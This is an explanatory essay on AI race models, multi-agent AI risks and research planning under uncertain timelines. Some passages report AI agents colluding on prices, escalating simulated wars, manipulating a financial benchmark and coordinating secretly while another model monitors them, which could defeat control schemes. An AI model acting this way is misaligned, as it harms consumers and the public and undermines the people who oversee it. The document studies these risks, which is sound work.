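A larger change came in 2025. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January, and the Center decided to spend most of its research effort on experiments with language models. In its plans for the year, the Center said it wanted expertise and contacts in AI companies, government institutes and the wider AI safety community because many promising remedies would have to go through them. Negotiation between models was one of three candidate topics, but the Center chose "personas", the bundles of character traits that models acquire in training. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that this work included experiments on whether training AI in games where one side's gain is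 the other's loss makes it spiteful in general.

The other main topic since then has been safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. This work develops the idea behind surrogate goals. In 2025 the Center began drafting proposals for how AI companies could encourage future systems to use safe Pareto improvements, and planned to turn the proposals into practical requests in 2026. Its researchers acknowledge that AI systems might not adopt these improvements even though everyone would benefit. One reason is that a system that expects protection from the worst outcomes may make more aggressive demands.

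Both topics closely match the two directions that the 2022 series recommended: preventing catastrophic bargaining decisions and understanding how AI acquires preferences that lead to conflict. The Center has therefore changed its methods more than its aims. It did not cite shorter timelines as a reason for the 2025 change, but its plans for human-level research assistants and for scenarios of near-term AI progress suggest that it took seriously the possibility that advanced AI would arrive soon.

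## A model in which the expected arrival date changes an AI race

Developers who believe that advanced AI is close may take risks that they would avoid in a longer race. The expected date then affects the danger as well as the time left to prepare. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled this effect mathematically in *To regulate or not*. They cited the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI to show how widely beliefs about timing vary, and worked out how developers would behave if advanced AI were near and if it were distant.

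### The race

Two developers compete to dominate an area of AI. This takes *W* rounds of work, and the first to finish wins a prize, *B*. In every round, they also split a smaller benefit, *b*, such as income from current products, in proportion to their speed.

A safe developer pays a cost, *c*, for precautions in each round. An unsafe developer skips them and works *s* times as fast, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. It runs a risk, *p*, of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. It also has a probability, *f*, in each round of being caught skipping precautions and earning no income for that round.

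Each developer either plays safe in every round, plays unsafe in every round, or starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. Developers who do badly tend to imitate those who do well. Han and colleagues ask whether one safe developer is more likely to take over a population of unsafe ones than one unsafe developer is to take over a population of safe ones. In a large population, the safe developer's takeover is more likely, and safe play spreads, if its average payoffs per round against one safe and one unsafe rival add up to more than an unsafe developer's.

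### When the prize is near

If the prize is near, *B*/*W* is much larger than *b*, so income and costs hardly matter. Two safe developers share the prize and get *B*/2*W* each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner but may lose everything, so each gets (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W* on average. Safe play is better for both when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But safe play may not spread even then. A safe developer gets *B*/2*W* against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, which always finishes first. An unsafe developer gets (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Adding up each developer's two payoffs shows that safe play spreads only when

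*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of disaster is between them, unsafe play spreads even though both developers would do better if both took precautions. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include one that skips precautions and wins.

For a numerical example, take *B* = 10,000, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, as Han and colleagues do, and suppose that the risk of disaster is 40% and the chance of discovery 35%. If the prize is 100 rounds away, a developer's average payoff per round is:

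| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays safe** | 51.0 | 1.4 |
| **Plays unsafe** | 90.9 | 46.1 |

If two developers both play safe, each gets 50 from the prize and 2 from income, minus 1 for precautions, for a total of 51. But the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both play unsafe and get 46.1 each.

### When the prize is distant

Now suppose that the prize is a million rounds away and nothing else has changed. It adds only about a hundredth of a point per round, so income decides the outcome. Two safe developers each earn *b*/2 − *c*, and two unsafe ones each earn (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*²)*b*/2. Safe play is better for both when

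*p* > 1 − (*b* − 2*c*) / [*b*(1 − *f*²)].

Speed no longer appears in the formula. With these numbers the threshold is 43%, so at a 40% risk both developers would do slightly better by skipping precautions.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays safe** | 1.005 | 1.440 |
| **Plays unsafe** | 0.945 | 1.058 |

Yet each developer does better by playing safe, whatever its rival does. If an unsafe developer is caught in a given round, its safe rival gets the whole market for that round. So safe play spreads, and each developer earns about 5% less than if both were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

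If developers in this example either always play safe or always play unsafe, unsafe play spreads in races of up to about 18,800 rounds. It leaves both developers worse off than safe play would in races of up to about 9,400 rounds, and better off in races between 9,400 and 18,800 rounds. In longer races, safe play spreads, although unsafe play would leave both better off.

### Regulating without knowing the date

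A rule that forces both developers to take precautions raises their payoffs by 11% if the prize is 100 rounds away. If the prize is a million rounds away, the same rule prevents them from earning 5% more. A policy that encourages speed suits a distant prize but not a near one. The regulator could wait until it knows how far away the prize is, but if the prize is near, two unsafe developers will finish in 67 rounds.

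Inspections don't solve this problem because they have almost no effect when the prize is near. They do encourage safe play in the distant race, but the model already has too much of it there. Even if inspectors caught every violation and took all the offender's income, an unsafe developer would still average 90 a round against a safe rival, compared with 51 for playing safe. Han and colleagues suggest controlling developers' speed when the prize is near. Taking the prize away from developers caught playing unsafe would also work, because it has the same effect on them as a disaster, but in this example the regulator would have to catch about 63% of them.

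According to the paper, a regulator needs to know only whether the prize is near or distant, not the exact date. Telling near from distant may be no easier, given how far apart the forecasts of 2026 are. The boundary between the two also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were ten times as large, the first change in the example would come at 94,000 rounds instead of 9,400. Regulators who agree about the date could therefore disagree about the rule if they estimate the size of the prize differently.

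The argument for encouraging risk is much weaker than the argument for restraining it, because the model counts only the developers' gains and losses. One extension includes the harm a disaster does to a safe rival, but not the harm to the public. In the distant race above, skipping precautions loses its advantage if a disaster harms outsiders by more than about 13% of what a safe developer earns.

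Averaging payoffs per round also favours speed. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones, and each may lose its share. Near the prize, they do better than two safe developers at low risk only because they finish in fewer rounds. Averaging per round makes sense if developers can immediately start another equally valuable race, but not if the prize is unique. If total payoffs are used instead, safe play near the prize is better for both developers at any level of risk, but unsafe play still spreads up to a risk of 67%.

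The model also understates the risk to developers who copy their rivals. Against an unsafe rival, a copier plays unsafe in every round after the first, but the payoff formula gives it no risk of disaster. If the copier ran the same risk as its rival, copying would spread in the distant race exactly when safe play was better for both. Some of the paper's distant-race dilemmas would then disappear, though not the one in the example.

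### Unequal beliefs and real players

The model assumes that both developers know the length of the race, but in practice they may disagree about it. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that current language-model methods will lead to superintelligence.

Suppose one developer in the example thinks the prize is 100 rounds away and skips precautions, while the other thinks it is a million rounds away and takes them. If the first is right, it averages 90.9 and its rival averages 1.4. If the second is right, the first loses only 6% of what it would have earned by taking precautions. A developer who is unsure therefore has a strong reason to act as if the race were short. The published version of *To Regulate or Not* makes the related point that believing there is a race can create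 one.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of the race in which nobody knew how long it would last. They analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

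People in the 60% and 90% groups played unsafe about equally often, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Players were more likely to choose unsafe after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. Both results come from exploratory analysis, and the second is weaker because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Because all the groups faced the same rule for ending the race, the experiment can't show whether people take more risks when they expect the race to be short.

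Han and colleagues also assume that developers are identical apart from their strategies and cannot negotiate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that such models focus on winner-takes-all races, whereas AI companies could also test systems together or agree to share extraordinary profits. If both developers in the near race had to split the prize equally whoever won, an unsafe developer would average about 46 instead of 91 against a safe rival, so playing safe would yield more. The agreement would have to be binding, because the winner would want to keep everything.

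Other recent models drop the assumption that disaster mainly harms whoever causes it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race to deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it, because coming second would be worse. For example, a player who expects to lose 10 by leading and 30 by following will race, although both players would be better off if neither did. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), however, finds that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. The important difference may be whether a player makes itself safer by holding back. If its rival will cause the disaster anyway, shared risk gives it no reason to do so.

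### Attacking before the balance shifts

A state that expects to lose a race can also attack its rival. Whether it has reason to depends on how fast power is shifting. In the earlier example of two countries that dispute a territory worth 100, A attacks because its chance of winning a war will drop from 60% to 20% within a year and B faces a commitment problem.

A slower shift can remove A's reason to attack. Suppose the territory brings in 10 a year, both countries value each year's income 10% less than the previous year's, and A's chance of winning falls by only four points a year. After the cost of fighting, a war is worth 40 to A now and would be worth 36 next year, or 32.4 at today's value. If B gives A this year's income of 10, waiting is worth 42.4 to A, so A does better to wait. In this example, B can no longer persuade A to wait if A's chance of winning will fall by more than about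 seven points in a year. A sudden advance is therefore more dangerous than a gradual one, even if both end on the same date.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which AGI could lead to a preventive war. They concluded that the probability is low, but a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The conclusion is based on political analysis of scenarios, not on a calculated probability.

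According to RAND's study, as quoted by the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. Import AI points out that convincing leaders that powerful AI is coming may help them prepare, but may also give them a reason to attack.

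There are practical obstacles to such an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns, however, that a government might think it could keep a limited attack from growing into a larger war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes war less likely, but that clear signs of an intelligence explosion in a rival's AI could change their minds.

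*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states misjudge each other's progress, so a quick and transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself leads developers to neglect safety and security. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. Karl Mueller adds that a state might attack because it feared such a breakthrough, even if the breakthrough were impossible. The race model fits Brundage's argument better, but it cannot test Kreps's argument because it includes no hidden progress for rivals to misjudge.

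### From developers to AI agents

The players in these models are developers or states, so the results apply to AI agents only by analogy. An agent bargaining for a company may have no prize to win and no way to skip safety work. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the race from the human experiment and found that their strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's. It also warns that games between prompted models are not samples from the evolving population that the theory describes. So neither the theory nor the human experiment reliably predicts what an AI agent will do, even when it faces the same payoffs as a developer.

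## The 2025 report on multi-agent risks from advanced AI

Researchers have begun to study AI agents themselves, because models of a race between developers offer little insight into how those agents will treat each other. Hammond and colleagues surveyed this work in a report that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. Its 44 authors include Clifton, who wrote the 2020 agenda, and The Anh Han, first author of the race model.

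Clifton's agenda was mainly about transformative AI, whereas the 2025 report starts from agents that companies and armed forces already use. Hammond and colleagues conceded that groups of advanced agents were "still relatively rare", but adoption has continued since. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer report in the August 2026 revision of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have all adopted generative AI for pricing. If the 2025 report's argument rests on systems like these, much of it should hold even if high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is fifty years away.

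### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to act together. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters (77.5%), while copies without this training failed in 2 (5%). Teaching the models different rules almost guaranteed a clash, but testing either model alone would have missed the problem, because each would have done well among cars that followed its own rule.

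Conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. Hammond and colleagues use the word for the overuse of a shared resource as well as for war. One of their examples is a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which language models controlled eight simulated countries. All five models escalated disputes, even when the starting conditions were neutral and peaceful options were available.

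Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. Many German petrol stations began to use adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Economists found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to keep prices high at drivers' expense. They also cite evidence that language models can sometimes coordinate secretly while another model monitors them.

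More capable AI agents should miscoordinate less, because agents that communicate well can agree on a plan. But they could make conflict and collusion worse, because they are also better at pursuing interests that clash with those of other agents or the public.

### Seven risk factors

The report lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Four of them need only a short explanation:

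- **Information asymmetries:** one agent knows something that another does not, and may gain by misleading it. In one experiment, a trading program that was rewarded for profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.
- **Network effects:** small errors grow as information passes between agents. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly. The share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining accuracy each time.
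- **Emergent agency:** a group acts as if it had abilities or goals that none of its members has, as when termites build a mound. Hammond and colleagues knew of no clear case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.
- **Multi-agent security:** attackers can combine agents that seem safe separately. In one study, single models produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but a strong model and a weaker one without safeguards succeeded together 43% of the time.

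The other three are selection pressures, destabilising dynamics and commitment problems.

Selection pressures determine which kinds of agent spread. These pressures include training and the choices of companies and customers, who keep the agents that perform well and replace the rest. The result depends on how they measure performance. Suppose an agent can either earn 3 for its owner, or earn 2 and cost a rival 4. The first choice is better if the developer rewards earnings, but the second is better if the developer rewards the owner's lead over the rival, which would be 6 instead of 3. A developer who ranks agents against each other could therefore produce a spiteful one unintentionally.

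Destabilising dynamics occur when agents keep reacting to each other's reactions. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Suppose, for example, that seller A always charges 1% less than seller B, and B always charges 25% more than A. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds. Either rule would be harmless against a seller with a fixed price. If B added only 1%, the multiplier would be just below 1 and the price would slowly fall. A small change to one agent can therefore make a stable system unstable.

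Such loops are most dangerous when they run faster than people can react. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times that of the same period a day earlier. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues worry that agents built on the same few models could all try to sell at once.

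Commitment problems can block agreements that would benefit everyone, but solving them can also make threats more effective, as Clifton warned in his agenda. For example, ransomware victims are more likely to pay if the hacker can guarantee to restore their data. A threat is also more believable if no human can cancel it, which gives whoever makes it a reason to hand control to a machine. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated.

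Keeping a person in charge does not always help. In 2003 an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it. Hammond and colleagues see more promise in reputation, because an agent that wants to be feared has to carry out its threats even when doing so harms it. For this to work, agents would need permanent identifiers, since they could otherwise escape their reputations by changing their names.

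### Agents that set prices

Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round, each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, set a new price, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Nobody told them to collude, or that their competitor was an AI.

If the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first sells

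100 × *e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / [*e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + *e*^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1]

units, each of which costs it 1 to supply. The agents did not know this formula, which implies the following profits per round:

| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist would set | 34 | 34 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.66, firm 2 charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

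The firms face a prisoner's dilemma, but here customers are better off if both defect.

Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. One stressed long-run profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, and profits with the first were close to a monopolist's. To find out why, they reset some runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, so avoiding retaliation seems to be part of the reason for the high prices.

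They collected these results around the end of 2023, but report that the pattern also holds for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that the pattern depends on how a company sets up its agents. They studied a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a single price each round could keep prices high. Other agents saw only summaries of their own results and chose a probability for each possible price every 25 rounds. When these agents competed with each other, their prices fell towards the competitive level. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

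Simulated markets with two sellers are much simpler than the market for air travel. People also often check an agent's prices. Bichler and colleagues note that some commercial systems only prepare price changes for a human operator to approve. But an operator who sees profits rise has little reason to object.

### Agents that share a resource

In 2024 Piatti and colleagues built GovSim to test whether groups of AI agents can share a resource without destroying it. They tried 15 language models in three scenarios: a fishery, a pasture and a polluted river. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

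Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, repeated the fishery simulation with newer models and new rules. Five agents fish a lake that holds 100 units, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to 100. They can take 10 each indefinitely, and each needs only 7 to survive. If they take 12 each, the stock falls to 40 and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40, which is less than the 60 they would need to take 12 each in the third round.

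Rehm ran eight models five times each. In 52.5% of these 40 runs, the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. When the agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, 75% of groups succeeded. The improvement may be due to chance (p = 0.21 after correcting for the number of comparisons). It also disappeared when fish became scarce. When the lake shrank until it could only just feed five agents on average, 5% of groups succeeded with or without laws. When it shrank further, none succeeded without laws and 2.5% did with them.

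Under severe scarcity, a group could save itself by expelling a member early. Agents often proposed this but usually voted it down. Rehm showed voters different versions of one expulsion law. They approved it 8% of the time when a preview named the victim, and 55% when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no effects. What a ballot shows may therefore matter as much as the agents' values.

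It is hard to say whether newer models are better at sharing. Some of the community survived to the last round in 72.5% of Rehm's runs without laws, compared with 54% in GovSim, but the rules were different. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a similar game in which one agent is a king with power over the rest. GPT-4o agents lasted all 12 rounds, while agents based on the newer o3 and GPT-5 lasted 7.2 and 3.8 rounds on average. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites other experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

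*CoopEval* (2026) suggests a reason. It reports that modern models consistently defect in four social dilemmas when no mechanism supports cooperation, most often 100% of the time. The incentives in such games favour defecting, so a model that reasons better may follow them more reliably.

### Hundreds of agents

The strongest recent evidence comes from Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games. Half the strategies were meant to put the group first and half to put the agent first. Each model described its strategies in words and then turned them into programs. This produced 9,216 programs, which the researchers could run in groups of up to 256 with little computation.

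In the simplest game, each player can keep one unit or contribute it to a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. If everyone contributes, each gets 2, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. In a group of 4, a player who contributes gets back half a unit, so she loses 0.5. In a group of 64, she gets back only 1/32 of a unit and loses 0.97. The group's gain is the same in both cases, but a player in the larger group gains nearly twice as much by keeping her unit.

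Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of better-paid users. The table shows how well the groups did in the end, where 0% is the lowest possible total reward and 100% the highest:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common pot | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

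In groups of 64, at most 19% of users still had an agent that put the group first. Small groups did better partly because some happened to consist entirely of cooperators, and these groups earned more than others and attracted imitators. If half of all users choose cooperative agents, about one in sixteen random groups of four is entirely cooperative, while almost no group of 64 is.

An earlier experiment on selection, by Vallinder and Hughes in 2024, found large differences between models. Over successive generations, cooperation stayed at 80–90% among Claude agents but declined from about 70% among GPT-4 agents. Those agents played in pairs, so each could reward or punish a particular partner. In the games of Willis and colleagues, the agents are anonymous and cannot talk, so reputation cannot support cooperation. The users also switch to whatever earns the highest payoff, with no loyalty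 or switching costs. The results are therefore a warning about large, anonymous systems, such as thousands of assistants using one online service, more than a forecast for AI agents in general.

### Would aligning each system be enough?

An alignment researcher could object that these are failures of individual systems, since the lake would not end up empty if every AI did what its owner really wanted and no owner wanted that.

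Hammond and colleagues reply that agents can do what their owners want and still harm each other, as when two companies' systems both exceed the quota on a shared data link. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help, because private information and commitment problems can keep even capable agents from reaching a deal.

The objection is stronger if "aligned" means that an AI cares about everyone, not just its owner. Such agents would have no reason to exceed the quota. But a company may not want to buy an agent that gives its competitors' interests equal weight, and the simulated users in Willis and colleagues' study mostly abandoned such agents in large groups. Even when all 64 Gemini strategies sharing a resource were meant to put the group first, they achieved only about half of the possible welfare.

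One AI could also represent several people at once, which would replace a negotiation between agents with a decision by a single agent. Hammond and colleagues consider this a partial solution, because someone still has to decide how to weigh the people's conflicting wishes.

Alignment remains necessary. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI have one system check another, and they fail if the two collude. Research that makes AI systems better at trusting each other could therefore backfire if those systems are not aligned. But even perfectly aligned agents can do little to stop owners who are determined to harm each other.

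### Moltbook

In January 2026, Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch, seemed to offer a much larger experiment than any laboratory could run. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents and describes the site as having no human users in the loop. Early posts included the doctrines of a religion called "Crustafarianism", which looked to some people like a culture the agents had invented.

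Security researchers soon found that the site had left its database exposed. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) adds that the site had weak or no checks on whether a person or an agent was running an account, and that readers cannot tell from public posts how much came from human prompting. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that even the real agents were following human directions to some extent, since each runs instructions from the platform's own files.

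Upvotes on Moltbook were also lopsided, with the top 10% of posts receiving 96.64% of them, according to an analysis cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the interaction may be largely a thin imitation of what people do online. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of emergent agency. To show that a group of agents has developed a goal of its own, researchers would need to know who wrote each agent's instructions.

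### The recommendations and what followed

Hammond and colleagues group their recommendations under evaluation, mitigation and collaboration.

The report recommends that developers stop testing systems only in isolation. It proposes measuring how well models cooperate, checking whether groups have dangerous abilities that single models lack, and comparing simulations with real deployments. Researchers have made the most progress in this area. Willis and colleagues have released their tests for others to use, and *CoopEval* provides a standard comparison of models. But these experiments all use simple games, and there has been less progress on comparing simulations with real deployments.

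To reduce these risks, the report suggests secure ways for agents to communicate, methods for agents to reward each other's cooperation, and automatic pauses, like those on stock exchanges, when a system becomes unstable. In early 2025, the methods for rewarding cooperation had worked only with simple learning programs, but researchers have since begun to try related ideas on language models. *CoopEval* compares several mechanisms, including repeated play and reputation. Rehm's lawmaking agents are another attempt, with mixed results so far.

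Collaboration is meant to bring in lawyers, security experts and financial regulators. A difficult legal question is who pays when several agents together cause harm that no developer or user intended or could have expected. Regulators have begun to address pricing. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, who warned companies in a 2026 speech that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The speech did not create a rule or settle how to divide blame between two companies whose agents never communicated.

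### If HLMI were fifty years away

The risks in the report differ greatly in how capable AI has to be before they arise:

| Evidence so far | Examples |
|---|---|
| Seen outside the laboratory | Pricing algorithms that raise petrol margins; trading programs that worsen a crash; AI companies' data-collecting programs that overload small websites |
| Seen in experiments with language models | Agents that keep prices high, exhaust a shared resource, escalate military disputes or pass on growing errors |
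| Likely to need far more capable systems | Agents that inspect each other's workings to make binding treaties or threats; groups of agents that pursue goals of their own |

The risks in the first row would not change if HLMI were fifty years away. The overloaded websites that Willis and colleagues mention went down because several programs were competing to download training data. Most of the risks in the second row would probably move into the first as companies deploy more agents, because none of the experiments used anything close to HLMI. Only the third row depends heavily on future progress, and even there the date of HLMI is an imperfect guide, because an AI could make an irrevocable threat without being able to do every human job.

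A distant date for HLMI would weaken the case for working on multi-agent risks now more than the case for working on them at all. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for plausible, serious scenarios without waiting to agree on their probability, and several multi-agent risks are plausible and serious on any timeline. If HLMI is fifty years away, regulators could learn from failures such as overpriced petrol and crashed websites before agents took over more dangerous work. If it arrives in two years, agents may be running power grids and advising generals before anyone has tested how they behave together.

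## Planning research when the date is unknown

Researchers could finish some work on multi-agent risks within months, but other work would take five years or more. Whether to start the slow work now depends partly on the chance that advanced AI arrives before it is finished. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people preparing for transformative AI should plan for the whole range of plausible dates rather than a single one, guarding against an early arrival without giving up on projects that need time.

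### Ord's argument

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, partly because informed people disagree so much. He points out that they come from different fields and have evidence that no one person can fully judge. Many are also very unsure. Ord's main example is Kokotajlo. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, but it still included a more than 10% chance of a date after 2050. Ord divided this forecast by US presidential terms and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later ones. Under this forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

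A wide range of forecast dates does not justify picking whichever date is convenient. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as usual because the experts also find it plausible that it won't.

Some of the forecasts Ord cited have since changed. He reported that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had a median of 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that after METR's November assessment of Anthropic, Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics, so the disagreement Ord relies on remains. But someone who follows Ord's method should now give more weight to the next few years than he did. In July, Ord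 still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026).

The first of Ord's two pieces of practical advice is to hedge by spending more on preparing for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least ready then. Suppose a funder has $12 million and gives early arrival a 20% chance. Fast projects help only if AI arrives early, slow ones help only if it arrives late, and each doubling of the money for one kind of project adds as much value as the last. The best split is then proportional to each case's probability times how much the work matters in that case. If the work matters equally in both, fast projects get 20% of the money, or $2.4 million. If it matters twice as much when AI arrives early, the weights are 0.4 for early and 0.8 for late, so fast projects get a third, or $4 million.

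Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. He suspects, but isn't sure, that people who already work on the risks of advanced AI have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date.

Planning for an unknown date also means keeping some slow projects. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for readers. He gives transformative AI a 1-in-5 chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by a fifth. He used to think there was no time for another book, but now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument. A person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so losing a fifth of its value often won't change the choice. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years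 to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after they account for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

Ord also points to slow projects that grew. In 2009, he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago, one colleague was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord picked these successes in hindsight, and a list of failed movements and unread books would be less encouraging. The 80% applies only to the risk of being too late, so a planner also has to allow for the chance that a slow project fails for other reasons.

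### A five-year programme under four forecasts

Suppose a group is considering a five-year research programme on multi-agent risks that would start in December 2026 and produce all its results at the end. The alternative is a one-year project that costs the same because it employs five times as many people. To keep the comparison simple, assume that results are worth nothing if advanced AI arrives before they are ready. The programme is then the better choice if its payoff is larger than the project's by more than this factor:

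(chance that the one-year project is ready in time) ÷ (chance that the five-year programme is ready in time)

The pooled forecast from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, as Adamczewski tabulated it, gives a 20% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2031, and so an 80% chance that the programme finishes first. About half of that 20% was for years that have now passed without HLMI. Excluding those years raises the programme's chance to 80 out of 90, or 89%. The answers that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its LEAP panel imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which would give the programme a better than 80% chance of finishing first. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On their forecast, the chance that this will not have happened by the end of the programme's first year is also 35–65%,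 and it is lower by the end of the fifth.

| Forecast | Milestone | Chance that the programme is ready in time | Payoff needed, compared with the one-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI | About 89% | At most 1.13 times |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI | Over 80% | Less than 1.25 times |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | About 80% | At most 1.25 times |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Less than 35–65% | 2 to 5 times, on the assumptions below |

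The upper limits in the first three rows assume that the one-year project is certain to finish in time. In the last row, the project also has a 35–65% chance of being too late, but this risk affects both options equally and cancels out. The comparison then depends on how likely AI is to arrive between 2028 and 2031 if it has not arrived earlier. If that chance is a half, the programme must be twice as valuable as the project when both finish in time, and if it is four-fifths, five times as valuable.

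The milestones differ among the four rows, so their dates are not directly comparable. HLMI includes physical work, which LEAP's AGI does not. Ord's transformative AI could arrive before either, because AI might double the pace of science before it can wire a house. A group planning around transformative AI should therefore expect less time than the survey's HLMI forecast suggests.

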